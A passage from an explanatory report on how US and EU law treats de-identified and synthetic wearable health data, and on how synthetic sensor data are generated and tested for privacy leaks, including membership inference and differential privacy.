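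HHS uses laboratory results as an example of data with a low risk of re-identification. The results may be very distinctive, but they vary from test to test and rarely appear with names outside health care. Step counts are just as distinctive, but a fitness app may store the same day's counts with the user's email address. An expert who treated sensor data like a blood test would therefore underestimate the risk.

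Whether a file counts as de-identified can depend on who receives it. Suppose the study's file covers 10,000 people, and one in ten of them also uses the walking app with the same watch. A university laboratory that holds no named step counts would have nothing to match against the file, but the app's owner could match about 1,000 people by comparing daily totals. An expert could reasonably approve sharing the file with the laboratory but not with the app company.

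The expert must also decide which features a recipient could use to identify people. HHS describes a method called k-anonymity, which requires each released record to match at least k people on those features. If the features are only age band and sex, Joan matches many others. If they include her steps, nearly everyone in the file is unique, and the hospital could fix that only by coarsening the step data that researchers want.

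Some experts put an expiry date on their approval because technology and the availability of other data change. HHS doesn't require an expiry date, and copies that people already have aren't recalled when the approval expires.

Once a file meets either standard, the Privacy Rule no longer restricts it, although HHS accepts that some risk of identification remains. Neither standard requires a contract with the recipient. If the hospital later works out who a record describes, the Privacy Rule protects that record again, but HIPAA does not require a data buyer outside the health system to protect a record it re-identifies.

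### Consumer devices and state laws

HIPAA covers health plans, health care clearinghouses, providers that carry out certain standard transactions electronically, and companies that handle health data for them. A company that sells Joan a ring in a shop is usually none of these. If her hospital instead gives her the ring and pays the company to process the readings, HIPAA applies to the company as the hospital's business associate.

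The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices by device makers. Its Health Breach Notification Rule requires the makers of many health apps and connected devices to notify customers, the agency and sometimes the press after a breach of identifiable health data. Breaches include sharing data without the customer's authorisation as well as theft by hackers.

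In a 2012 privacy report, the FTC said that a company de-identifying data should take reasonable steps to make it unlinkable to a person or device, publicly promise not to re-identify it, and require recipients by contract to make the same promise. California, Washington and several other states later wrote similar conditions into law. As written, this approach is stricter than Safe Harbor because it isn't limited to a list of identifiers and it also binds recipients. But a ring company that keeps the original recordings could still match its "de-identified" copy to its accounts, so the protection depends partly on its promise not to.

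In 2024 the FTC also warned companies that quietly changing their terms to allow AI training on data they had already collected could be unfair or deceptive. That warning fits the sequence of events at Interaxon, which makes the Muse headband, but it is not a finding against the company.

Washington's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in March 2024, is broader than the FTC's rules. It protects health information that could reasonably be linked to a person, including vital signs and bodily functions. A company needs consent to collect more than its service requires, separate consent to share the data, and a signed authorisation to sell them. Consumers can sue over violations. Training a general AI model would probably go beyond providing the ring's service, but these duties don't apply if the training data meet the three conditions on de-identification.

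State laws also define "biometric" more broadly than HIPAA, which names finger and voice prints. Washington's definition includes walking patterns that contain identifying information. California's also covers sleep, health and exercise data, if a company uses or intends to use them to establish identity. Joan's step counts in a research file would probably not meet California's condition, but a log-in system that recognised her by her walk would.

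Several states have added brain data to their lists of sensitive information. California's law, in force since January 2025, covers information from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system but not anything a company infers from other signals, so it covers a Muse headband recording but not a guess about mood based on heart rate. Colorado's 2024 law is narrower in practice, because it covers biological data, including neural data, only when a company uses or intends to use them to identify people. A headband maker that trains a model to recognise sleep stages could argue that the law doesn't apply because it isn't identifying anyone. Montana and Connecticut have also passed laws on neural data. Removing names isn't enough by itself under any of these laws, but data that meet a state's full de-identification test generally lose its protection.

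### An American rule that ignores de-identification

The Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, most of which took effect in April 2025, restricts deals that would give certain foreign governments access to large amounts of Americans' data. It covers China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, as well as companies and people with specified ties to them. The rule applies to health data on more than 10,000 Americans within 12 months. Health data includes vital signs and logs of exercise habits, so a large set of files like Joan's would fall under the rule.

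The rule applies whether or not the data are de-identified, pseudonymised or encrypted. President Biden gave the reason in the 2024 executive order on which the rule rests: a government that already holds large datasets can use improving technology to re-identify records without names. Such a government is a very different attacker from the one HHS has in mind. It may have stolen hotel, insurance or staff records to compare with the file, and it has the resources to work on one person for months.

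A watch company with 50,000 American customers therefore can't sell their minute-level heart rate data to a Chinese AI developer, even if an expert has approved the data as de-identified under HIPAA. It can still make some other deals, such as hiring a vendor with ties to one of the named countries, if it meets federal security requirements. The rule also requires a company that sells such data to most other foreign buyers to forbid them to resell it to the named countries. The rule has exemptions, including some for federally funded research, and does little to restrict sales to buyers inside the United States.

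### The European test

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. A record is identifiable if someone could tie it to a person using means reasonably likely to be used. This test also appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). The GDPR's preamble lists cost, time and available technology among the factors to consider. Data that can't be tied to a person under this test are anonymous, and the regulation doesn't apply to them.

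Joan's file is pseudonymised data as long as the study keeps the key, so it is personal data for the study. The GDPR also gives it the stronger protection reserved for sensitive data because it concerns her health. The study needs a specific justification, such as her explicit consent or a research exception in law, and she keeps most of her rights over the file.

The question of whether it is personal data for someone who receives it without the key took longer to settle. In 2014 Europe's data protection authorities published a joint opinion with three tests: whether anyone could still single out a person, link her records or infer something about her. Joan's file fails all three, because her month of steps is unique, the walking app's data would link to it, and a model could estimate her risk of heart disease. The authorities used individual travel patterns as an example and concluded that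 they remain personal data for every recipient while anyone keeps the original records.

The EU's Court of Justice took a more flexible view in EDPS v SRB in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names and kept the key to the codes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, objected that the board hadn't told people that Deloitte would receive their comments.

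The court held that coded data are not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them. If Deloitte had no reasonable means of identifying the people who wrote the comments, the comments might not be personal data in its hands. But the board could identify those people, so it had to judge its duty to inform them from its own position at the time it collected the data, even though it removed the names before sending the comments.

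The ruling suggests that Joan's file may be anonymous when held by a laboratory that has no key, no other records of her and a contract against re-identification. The same file is personal data when held by the walking app's owner, because the owner can match the steps. The study must tell Joan about either recipient if it knows of them when it recruits her. If the study posts the file on an open website, the app's owner could read it, which makes a claim of anonymity hard to defend.

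The European Health Data Space, a separate law that entered into force in March 2025, will give researchers another way to access these data. Companies will have to make certain records, including data from wellness apps, available for research and some other purposes, mostly from March 2029. Researchers will need a permit and will work inside a secure system from which they can take out only anonymous results. They will receive anonymous data where these are enough for the project, and pseudonymised data otherwise. People can opt out, and the law forbids using the data to set insurance terms or to advertise. Researchers could use Joan's file without it being anonymous, since nobody outside the secure system would receive a copy.

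### Models trained on personal data

A developer might delete a person's data but keep the model trained on it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, either directly from the model or through its answers to queries.

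Authorities decide case by case, and the developer must supply evidence, such as its choice of training data and the results of attacks on the finished model. The board lists membership inference among the attacks to test. If membership inference worked on an ECG encoder, the developer could argue that being in its particular dataset reveals nothing sensitive. The opinion sets no threshold for passing, so an authority could accept or reject that argument.

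If a developer used the data unlawfully, authorities can fine the developer or restrict the model, and in serious cases order the dataset or the model erased. If the finished model is truly anonymous, the board considers that the earlier breach doesn't make later use of the model unlawful under the GDPR. This gives developers a reason to test for leaks, but it does little for customers who object to their data being used for training at all.

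The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete face recognition models built from users' photos, and in 2022 it required the company formerly called Weight Watchers to destroy algorithms built on children's data. The FTC issued both orders because of how the companies had obtained the data, regardless of whether the models leaked it. Under California's privacy law, personal information can now exist in an AI system that can output it. A model that only predicts sleep stages probably wouldn't count as such a system.

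### The proposal to change the European definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. According to *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), a summary by the law firm Jones Day, the package would have narrowed and clarified what counts as personal data. Under the Commission's text, information would not be personal data for an organisation that had no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if someone else could.

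Much of that resembles EDPS v SRB, but the text added that information would not become personal for its holder merely because a later recipient could identify the person. Under the court's earlier case law, giving data to someone who has the means to identify people can make the data personal for the sender too. Under the new text, a laboratory holding Joan's file could have treated it as anonymous and passed it to the app's owner without following the GDPR. heise online's *Digital "Omnibus"* reported that members of the European Parliament warned against the new definition and gave the passing on of pseudonymised data as an example.

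Member states opposed the revised GDPR definition of personal data from February 2026, when their draft dropped it. According to Digital Watch's *EU drops revised GDPR personal data definition amid regulatory pressure*, attention had already moved to guidelines on pseudonymisation that the EDPB was preparing. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the present definition, as White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, and adds standards for pseudonymisation. It also clarifies when a person counts as identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

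The Council can't change the law alone. In late October the Parliament hadn't yet agreed its own position, so negotiations between the two hadn't begun. Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting that position, said in July that the reform shouldn't amend the definition of personal data (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*). But the privacy campaign group noyb graded more than 1,000 amendments for its *Ranking* (2026) and found that many members of the largest group, the European People's Party, wanted to limit the GDPR's scope. The existing definition remains the law, and both the Council and Kaljurand want to keep it, but the outcome isn't certain.

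The Council would keep the definition, but it also backs an exception that would allow sensitive data to be processed to develop and operate AI systems, with additional safeguards. For a company that trains AI on heart-rate data, that exception could matter more than the definition, because the company would not have to claim that the data are anonymous.

### When synthetic data count as anonymous

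Regulators don't treat synthetic data as automatically outside privacy law. Many people assume it is, because a generator trained on Joan's file and thousands of others could produce invented months of heart rate and steps in which no row corresponds to her.

*A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram) compares guidance from three countries. The British regulator's 2023 guidance warns that synthetic data don't inherently protect the people whose data they are based on, and tells organisations to assess how identifiable people are in the synthetic data. Singapore's 2024 guidance notes that synthetic data can still leak information about individuals in the source data, and calls for an assessment of re-identification risk. South Korea's guidance allows fully synthetic data to count as either anonymous or pseudonymised, depending on the level of safety an organisation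 establishes through numerical and qualitative checks.

In all three countries, the organisation that makes or shares the data has to do this work, so calling a file synthetic is only the start of the legal assessment. The laws usually allow a very small remaining risk, as they do for ordinary anonymisation, but researchers have not agreed on a numerical threshold. Pilgram notes that studies of medical synthetic data often don't measure privacy at all.

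The GDPR leads to much the same result through its general test. If someone could use the synthetic months to learn that Joan took part, or to recover part of her record, the data may still be personal. Training the generator also uses her real data, so the study needs a legal justification for that step even if all the output is anonymous. Even with synthetic data, Interaxon would still have faced the question of whether it had told its customers enough.

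HIPAA has no separate category for synthetic data, so a hospital would most likely use the same two routes. Safe Harbor fits badly because its list was written for fields such as names and account numbers, and a generator's exact copy of Joan's month could pass. An expert could instead assess whether the recipient, with its likely resources, could identify anyone from the data. A company that shares the generator itself also has to consider the EDPB's opinion on models, since a recipient could query the model directly and produce as many records as it wanted.

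### How strict the rules should be

The case for flexible rules is that research is valuable and little harm is known. HHS points to treatment comparisons and health policy studies, which need large files from many sources. It defends Safe Harbor as a simple method that doesn't force every hospital to assume its recipients are skilled attackers. Strict rules would also affect minute-level data most, because a hospital can make such data safe only by removing the detail that makes it useful. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, describes the member states' retreat from the Commission's definition as a step in entirely the wrong direction.

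UK Biobank's 14 years without a known attack also support flexible rules, but this is evidence about approved researchers who signed contracts. It is much weaker evidence about files that anyone can download or data sold by brokers. The record so far therefore supports flexible rules for controlled access better than it supports releasing files without conditions.

The first argument for strict rules is that nobody can take back a leaked recording. Also, if the definition of personal data depends on who currently holds the data, a file's legal status can change. A laboratory may have no way to identify Joan today, but a company with her fitness account could buy the laboratory next year. The file would then become personal data, and somebody would have to notice the change. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, objected to the Commission's proposal because it "would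 significantly narrow the concept of personal data", and he and the EDPB were particularly concerned about pseudonymised data.

Some harms don't involve identifying anyone in the file. In September 2026 the EU's ethics advisers argued in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* that systems built on brain data need rules for devices, models and business practices as well as for each person's data. They acknowledge that many of the abilities that worry them are still unevenly developed. But a model trained on anonymous headband recordings could already be sold to an employer, who could use it on staff whose recordings were never in the training set. Applying HIPAA's list or the GDPR's definition to the training data would not protect those staff, who would have to rely on the rules for the recordings their employer makes.

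## How synthetic sensor data are made and how their privacy is tested

Regulators expect an organisation that shares synthetic data to check what the data still reveal about real people. How much they reveal depends largely on the generator (the model or procedure that produces the artificial records) and on how many people's data were used to build it.

### Kinds of generator

The simplest generator counts how often each value occurs in each column of a dataset and draws new values in the same proportions. Each column looks right by itself, but most of the links between columns are lost, so a synthetic minute might combine a sleeping person's heart rate with 118 steps. More complex generators try to preserve these links.

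A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks. One, called the generator, turns random numbers into artificial records, such as a day of heart rates. The other, called the discriminator, receives a mixture of real and artificial records and estimates which are real. After each batch, the software adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more. If training goes well, the discriminator eventually does little better than guessing.

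To train a diffusion model, software adds random noise to a real day of heart rates in many small steps until nothing recognisable remains. A neural network learns to estimate the noise at each step. To produce a new day, the software starts with pure noise and uses the network to remove a little at a time. If the developer also supplies labels during training, such as "stressed" and "resting", they can later request records with a particular label.

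Other generators measure selected statistics, add random noise to them, and draw artificial records that fit the noisy figures, instead of imitating whole records. For example, if 1,000 people wear a ring for one night and the software sorts them into four groups, the statistics could be the number of people in each group.

| | Real count | Count after noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slept under 7 hours, heart rate under 60 | 210 | 213 |
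| Slept under 7 hours, heart rate 60 or more | 290 | 288 |
| Slept 7 hours or more, heart rate under 60 | 320 | 319 |
| Slept 7 hours or more, heart rate 60 or more | 180 | 181 |

To create a synthetic person, the software picks a group at random, with probability proportional to its noisy count, so about 21 percent of synthetic people sleep little and have a low heart rate. Thirty columns with only two values each would give more than a billion groups, so the software instead measures many small tables of two or three columns and generates records that match them as closely as possible. AIM, the generator that researchers used on data from Oura rings, works this way. An older example, PrivBayes, links each column to a few others and adds noise both when it chooses the links and when it measures them.

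Sensor streams are harder to imitate than ordinary tables because a day of minute-level heart rates has 1,440 values, and each depends on those before it. *Synthetic data generation methods for longitudinal and time series health data* (Miletic and Sariyar, 2025) reviews 115 studies of synthetic health records that extend over time. Most of the studies used neural networks such as GANs and diffusion models. Hospital event records were the most common subject, and Miletic and Sariyar consider continuous and irregular series underexplored. A generator built for small tables can usually handle a stream only after someone has reduced it to summaries, such as one average per night.

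### Why a generator can copy real people

Nothing in the basic training of a GAN or a diffusion model discourages copying, because an exact copy of a real record looks completely realistic. If a diffusion model repeatedly removes noise from the same few hundred days of data, it can learn to reproduce those days instead of learning what days are generally like. As with encoders, training on more people makes this less likely.

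People with unusual records have less protection because no one else's record resembles theirs. Suppose Joan Pickett is the only one of 1,000 participants who works nights. If a generator trained on their data produces synthetic people who take thousands of steps between midnight and 6 a.m., it learned that pattern from her alone. The synthetic data can then reveal that someone like her took part, even without reproducing her whole record.

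Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, describe how an unusual person can leave a trace by adding a category that would otherwise be missing or by extending the range of a numerical variable. The data holder could delete such people before training, but this would remove the people most needed for a study of shift work and heart disease.

### Testing usefulness

Researchers usually begin by measuring fidelity. In *On the Trade-Off between Fidelity, Utility and Privacy of Synthetic Patient Data*, Adams, Birkenbihl and colleagues measured it for data from an Alzheimer's study, a German register of brain tumour patients and a file of Texas hospital discharges. They compared the spread of values in each column and the correlations between columns, then trained a classifier to tell real records from synthetic ones.

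These measures can disagree. In the Alzheimer's data, one generator gave some synthetic patients scores above 30 on a memory and thinking test with a maximum of 30. The classifier could identify synthetic patients from this one column, although the generator had preserved most of the other relationships. In the Texas data, the same generator scored 91 out of 100 on individual columns but only 52 on correlations.

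Utility tests measure how well the data work for a particular task. In "train on synthetic, test on real", a model is trained only on synthetic records and then makes predictions for real people whose data were not used to train the generator. Adams and colleagues trained a model to detect cognitive impairment and got an AUROC of 0.86 with synthetic data, against 0.90 with real data. Survival predictions for the brain tumour patients were almost equally good with either. On the Texas data, where the generator had distorted the correlations, performance fell substantially. In these three datasets, the correlation score was the best guide to utility.

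Researchers can also repeat a published analysis on the synthetic records. If a study found that people who sleep less have higher heart rates, they check whether the synthetic records show a difference in the same direction, with a similar size and margin of error. This is a demanding test for small effects, which a generator can easily blur or invent. Generators produce a different dataset each time, so one successful repetition may be luck. Pilgram cites a recommendation to average the results over ten synthetic datasets.

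*An evaluation of the replicability of analyses using synthetic health data* reports that some health studies using synthetic data haven't needed ethics approval, on the grounds that the data contain no patient information. That reasoning is sound only if the generator hasn't leaked anything about the patients.

### Distance to the closest real record

The most common privacy check measures how close synthetic records are to real ones. For each synthetic record, the software calculates the distance to the most similar real record, usually as the square root of the summed squared differences across columns. A distance of zero means the generator has reproduced a real record exactly.

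*Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Steier, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025), written by staff at the synthetic data company Gretel, describes a better distance test that adds a comparison group of real people whose data the generator never had. If the two groups are the same size, about half of the synthetic records should be closer to someone in the training data than to anyone in the comparison group, and a much larger share suggests that the generator copied its training data.

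Distance is a poor guide for sensor streams in particular. The table compares six minutes of Joan's real steps with two synthetic records.

| | Steps in each minute from 07:00 | Distance from Joan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joan's real record | 0, 0, 14, 96, 112, 118 | – |
| Her walk, starting a minute late | 0, 0, 0, 14, 96, 112 | 85 |
| An unrelated invented walk | 40, 40, 40, 80, 80, 80 | 81 |

The near-copy of Joan's walk is farther from her record than the invented walk is, because the delay shifts her values into the wrong columns. A small distance can also be harmless. For example, a synthetic record of six zeros at 3 a.m. would exactly match the records of hundreds of sleeping people and reveal nothing about any of them.

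Pilgram reports two further objections from an expert panel. One synthetic record may be the closest to several real people, which is a different risk from being the closest to one. A synthetic record may also match someone's age and sex but have the wrong diagnosis, so an attacker who trusted it would learn something false. Kaabachi, Despraz and colleagues add in *A Scoping Review of Privacy and Utility Metrics in Medical Synthetic Data* that attacks can succeed even when the synthetic data look dissimilar to the originals, and that some attackers can reconstruct real records from the published scores.

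Some evidence supports these measures. In *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2026) deliberately raised the privacy risk by putting real records into synthetic datasets and by training generators for too long. Most of the privacy measures they tested rose with the risk. Several of the team work for Aindo, a company that sells synthetic data software. The result suggests that these measures can detect large-scale copying, but a score averaged over 10,000 records would hardly change if the generator exposed only one person.

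### Membership inference against synthetic data

A more direct test is to simulate an attack on the synthetic data. In a simple attack, the data holder mixes people from the training data with an equal number of people who weren't in it and measures each person's distance to the closest synthetic record. The data holder then guesses that everyone below a cutoff distance was in the training data and counts how often the guess is right. This test is easy to run, but it has the same weaknesses as the distance measure.

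Stadler and colleagues used a stronger attack that looks for one person's influence on the synthetic dataset as a whole. The attacker has only the published synthetic data, Joan's record, a reference set of similar people and the software that trained the generator.

1. He draws 1,000 people from the reference set, trains a generator on them, produces several synthetic datasets and labels these "without Joan".
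2. He adds Joan's record to the same people, trains another generator and labels its output "with Joan".
3. He repeats this with other groups of 1,000.
4. He reduces each synthetic dataset to a list of summary figures, such as averages, counts or correlations.
5. He trains a classifier to tell from these figures whether a dataset came from a generator trained with Joan.
6. He gives the classifier the same figures for the published dataset.

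The usual score is the attacker's advantage, which is the rate of correct "with Joan" answers minus the rate of false ones. If the classifier answers "with Joan" for 80 percent of datasets made with her record and 30 percent of those made without it, the advantage is 0.5. An advantage of 0 means the attacker does no better than guessing, and 1 means the attacker is always right.

The attacker needs a reference set that closely resembles the private data, and Steier and colleagues call this assumption arguably unrealistic. A national survey such as NHANES could supply one for step counts, but few outsiders have a suitable set for EEG.

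The panel's background report shows how a data holder can make an attack look weaker than it is. Using ten health datasets with 20 columns each, the researchers simulated an attacker who looks for synthetic records that exactly match a person on a chosen set of columns. They tried every combination. On average, the attack became less successful as it used more columns, and its best result dropped sharply when it used all 20, because exact matches on every column are rare. A test that compares whole days of sensor readings could therefore miss an attack based on bedtime and total steps.

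The result also depends on the group of people an attacker chooses from. The same report simulated a study of 1,000 young people with HIV, drawn from the 2,172 in Ottawa. An attacker who already has a list of those 2,172 could guess at random who joined the study and be right 46 percent of the time, but would learn only who joined. An attacker who starts with all 322,835 young people in the city could learn someone's HIV status, but a random guess would be right only 0.3 percent of the time, and the simulated attack was also much less precise than with the shorter list. Published tests often measure the first kind of attack but describe the harm that the second would cause.

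The panel therefore recommends comparing the attack with guesswork. For the widely used F1 score, which combines how many participants the attack finds with how often it is right, the formula is

F_rel = (F_attack − F_guess) / (1 − F_guess).

In the Ottawa example, an attacker who guessed that everyone on the shorter list was a participant would have an F1 score of 0.63, so an attack that scored 0.70 would have a relative score of only 0.19.

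### Differential privacy

A failed attack doesn't prove that data are safe, because a better one may succeed later. Differential privacy instead sets a limit that applies to every attack. A generator M meets the standard if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and for every set S of possible outputs. Pr means probability, e is about 2.718, and ε is the privacy budget. If D includes Joan and D′ doesn't, no synthetic dataset can be more than e^ε times as likely with her record as without it. The inequality also applies with D and D′ exchanged.

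For example, if Joan sleeps little and has a low heart rate, the real count for her group is 210 with her data and 209 without it. Because the software adds random noise to the count, it could report 213 in either case. More noise makes the two cases harder to tell apart but also makes the count less accurate.

The formula also limits how sure an attacker can become. Suppose he thinks Joan is equally likely to have taken part or not, so the odds are 1 to 1. The published data can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. At ε = 1 they rise to at most 2.72 to 1, which is a probability of 2.72 / 3.72, or 73 percent. At ε = 5 they rise to at most 148 to 1, or about 99 percent. The table also includes an attacker who starts out thinking there is a 1 percent chance that she took part.

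| ε | Maximum certainty, starting from 50% | Maximum certainty, starting from 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60.0% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

These are worst cases, which hold even if the attacker knows every other record in the dataset and the generator produces the most revealing output possible. Measured attacks are usually much less successful, and Kaabachi and colleagues cite work arguing that differentially private methods resist practical attacks even when the formal guarantee is weak. So although an ε of 5 guarantees very little, the actual protection may be good.

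Once a generator has met the standard, its owner can produce any number of synthetic records without using up more of the privacy budget. But the guarantee covers only what an attacker learns from Joan's participation. If the data show that people who walk slowly tend to be older, anyone can use that to guess her age, whether or not she took part.

Many generators use a looser version of differential privacy that adds a small number, δ, to the right-hand side of the formula. Adams and colleagues set δ to one divided by the number of patients.

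Experts don't agree on what counts as a small ε. Pilgram lists research papers that treat values from 0.1 to just under 10 as low or acceptable, while companies and governments have used values from 0.1 to more than 18.

### Rows and people

The unit of protection is whatever the developer counts as one record. If a record is a ten-second segment of EEG, for example, protecting each record does little for a person who contributes many.

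Suppose the heart study protects each of Joan's 30 days as a separate row at ε = 1. Removing one day changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e, but removing all 30 can change it by a factor of up to e³⁰, or about 10 trillion. Joan's full 30-day record is therefore protected only at ε = 30, which puts no practical limit on how certain an attacker can become about whether her data were used. In general, if each row is protected at ε, a person with k rows is protected only at kε.

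To give a participant ε = 1 for a whole month by protecting each day separately, the study would have to protect each of the 30 days at ε = 1/30, which adds about 30 times as much noise to a simple count as ε = 1 per day. It could instead combine her 30 days into one row of averages, which needs less noise but removes day-to-day changes. An ε reported for sensor data is therefore almost meaningless unless the report also states what it protects, such as one day or a person's whole record.

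### Do synthetic data escape the trade-off?

Stadler and colleagues subtitled their paper *Anonymisation Groundhog Day* because they think synthetic data repeat the failure of earlier anonymisation methods. They argue that synthetic data detailed enough to preserve fine patterns also preserve traces of unusual people, and that hiding those people loses some of the patterns. They also think this trade-off is harder to predict than with older methods such as deleting a column, because nobody can tell in advance which details a generator will keep.

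The study, whose peer-reviewed version appeared in 2022, tested its attack mainly on samples of 1,000 hospital discharge records from Texas. The attack failed almost completely against five patients chosen at random, but did much better against five with unusual records, such as very high hospital charges. When a GAN with no formal privacy protection generated the synthetic data, the attacker's advantage against one of these unusual patients was more than 0.995.

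Two differentially private generators should have prevented this. At ε = 0.1 the advantage can't exceed about 0.11, yet it was above 0.9 for two of the five unusual patients. The team found that the software read the range of each number and the list of categories directly from the real data, before adding any noise. When they supplied this information from another source, most of the leak disappeared.

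That repair made the data much less accurate. Accommodation charges in the real samples averaged between $9,000 and $11,000. With ranges taken from elsewhere, even a generator without added noise produced averages of $218,000 to $232,000. Taking the ranges from the real data cut that generator's typical error from $215,000 to $9,000, but exposed three of the five unusual patients again.

The researchers also trained models to predict a patient's risk of dying, using five categories. With 1,000 records, accuracy was 72.2 percent for real data, 70.5 percent for conventionally anonymised data, 68.0 percent for synthetic data without formal protection and 62.0 percent for synthetic data protected at ε = 10. With 5,000 records, accuracy was 74.2 percent for real data and 68.4 percent for synthetic data at ε = 10. The gap was smaller than with 1,000 records, so the accuracy lost to protection depends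 heavily on the size of the dataset.

Conventional anonymisation, which removed rare records and merged categories, was not clearly better than synthetic data at protecting privacy. It protected two of the five unusual patients almost completely by deleting their records, but left the other three badly exposed. Synthetic data protected those three better but was less accurate.

Sarmin, Sarkar and colleagues reply in *Synthetic Data: Revisiting the Privacy-Utility Trade-off* (2024) that the attack was too easy. The datasets without the target contained no other unusual patients, so the classifier only had to detect whether any extreme value was present. When the team added a different unusual patient to those datasets, false alarms rose sharply. They also point out that Stadler and colleagues capped extreme values before conventional anonymisation but not before generating synthetic data.

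Both objections are reasonable, and a fair comparison should treat the two methods alike. In a rerun with capped values, a generator without formal privacy protection gave 72 percent accuracy, compared with 65 percent for conventional anonymisation in groups of at least ten. The attacker's advantage was also lower for the generator, at 0.65 to 0.71 compared with 0.78. Only some generators beat the conventional method, but at least one did in each of the three datasets.

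The privacy figures in the rerun are hard to trust. PrivBayes has an advantage of 0.75 at ε = 0.1, about seven times the limit, so either the software leaked information or the test measured something else. Sarmin and colleagues say the original violation of differential privacy occurred because datasets with and without the target had different distributions. But the guarantee has to hold for any two datasets that differ by one record, even when that record has an extreme value. The explanation that the software read its settings from the real data is more convincing.

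Adams and colleagues ran the attack on their own three datasets and found that it had little success on average, though some unusual Texas patients were more exposed. Their results do support the argument that stronger privacy protection makes synthetic data less faithful to the original. Adding differential privacy to their best generator cut its correlation score from 73 to 3 out of 100 on the Alzheimer's data, which had only 690 patients, and from 71 to 58 on the much larger tumour register. Conventional anonymisation preserved the correlations best, but an attacker could infer some hidden facts about Texas patients far more reliably from the anonymised data than from any of the synthetic versions.

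The most promising way to ease the trade-off between privacy and usefulness is to choose a better generator, though the noise added for privacy still removes some detail. Kaabachi and colleagues note that methods based on small noisy tables have recently been more useful than differentially private GANs, and in some cases more useful than generators with no formal protection. PrivBayes, which Stadler and colleagues tested, is an early method of this type. All these experiments used tables with one row per patient or a few clinic visits, so they provide little evidence of how much of a minute-level recording would survive.

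### How often researchers check, and what experts advise

Kaabachi and colleagues reviewed 73 studies of synthetic medical data published between January 2018 and July 2024. Seventy tested how useful or realistic the data were. Protecting privacy was a purpose of the synthetic data in 67 studies, but only 31 of those (46 percent) measured privacy. Most of the 31 judged it by how similar the synthetic records were to real ones. Only eight of the 73 studies used differential privacy.

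Privacy reporting is worse for data collected over time, the kind closest to what wearables produce. Miletic and Sariyar found that 30 percent of the 115 studies they reviewed reported any measure of privacy. About 6 percent used differential privacy, often without giving its settings. Some of the researchers wanted extra training data and did not plan to publish it, so not every omission is a failing. But a reader who finds one of these datasets online usually can't tell what protection it offers.

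The expert panel's 13 privacy specialists tried to set a standard by voting on proposed rules in three anonymous rounds during 2024. The ten rules they agreed on appear in the journal version of July 2025. The panel advises against using similarity alone as evidence of privacy. It wants data holders to test membership inference and attribute inference, and to state what they assume an attacker already knows. It also advises against testing only people the data holder considers vulnerable, as Stadler and colleagues did in part, because the person most at risk may not have been selected.

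For attribute inference, the panel recommends comparing predictions about people in the training data with predictions about people outside it. If synthetic ring data allow an attacker to predict depression with an AUROC of 0.70 for participants and 0.69 for everyone else, the attacker has learned a general link between sleep and depression, but almost nothing specific to the participants. An AUROC of 0.90 for participants and 0.60 for others would indicate a serious leak.

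The panel also considers ε inadequate as the only evidence of privacy unless it is close to zero, so data holders should still test differentially private data by running privacy attacks on it. Two of the 13 experts were unsure about this rule and would have accepted "small" values of ε.

The panel couldn't agree on how much leakage is acceptable. Several research teams treat a relative F1 score of 0.2 as the limit for membership inference, but the experts typically neither agreed nor disagreed with that figure. Some thought there was too little evidence for it, and others feared that any default number would lead people to ignore the sensitivity of the data. A data holder who follows all ten recommendations must therefore still decide alone whether the synthetic data are safe enough to publish.

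## Synthetic wrist signals for detecting stress

Watches from Fitbit, Garmin and Samsung estimate their wearers' stress. To build such a feature, a developer needs recordings of people known to be stressed at the time, and these are scarce. Ehrhart and colleagues recorded 35 people while startling them with air horns, but data protection law prevented another team from getting the recordings. So Lange, Wenzlitschke and Rahm (2024), in *Generating Synthetic Health Sensor Data for Privacy-Preserving Wearable Stress Detection*, used WESAD, the public dataset of 15 volunteers also used in the Leipzig identification attack, to test whether synthetic signals could replace the volunteers' own.

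### Training on 14 people and testing on the fifteenth

The team reduced each of the wrist device's signals to one value a second and cut the recordings into 60-second windows labelled "stress" or "non-stress". One value a second is too slow to follow individual heartbeats, and in the real data the reduced pulse signal had no significant correlation with the label. Skin conductance mattered most, and a simple formula that used only conductance detected stress with an F1 score of 76.9 out of 100.

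The researchers compared three generators, including a conditional GAN and DoppelGANger, which is also a GAN. The conditional GAN receives a label along with random numbers, so its user can request a minute of stress or calm. DoppelGANger uses separate networks for the labels, the signals, and each signal's lowest and highest values.

The third generator was a differentially private version of the conditional GAN, which the team trained at ε = 10, 1 and 0.1. The software added noise only when training the discriminator. This protects both networks, because the one that produces the synthetic signals never receives real data and learns only from the discriminator's feedback.

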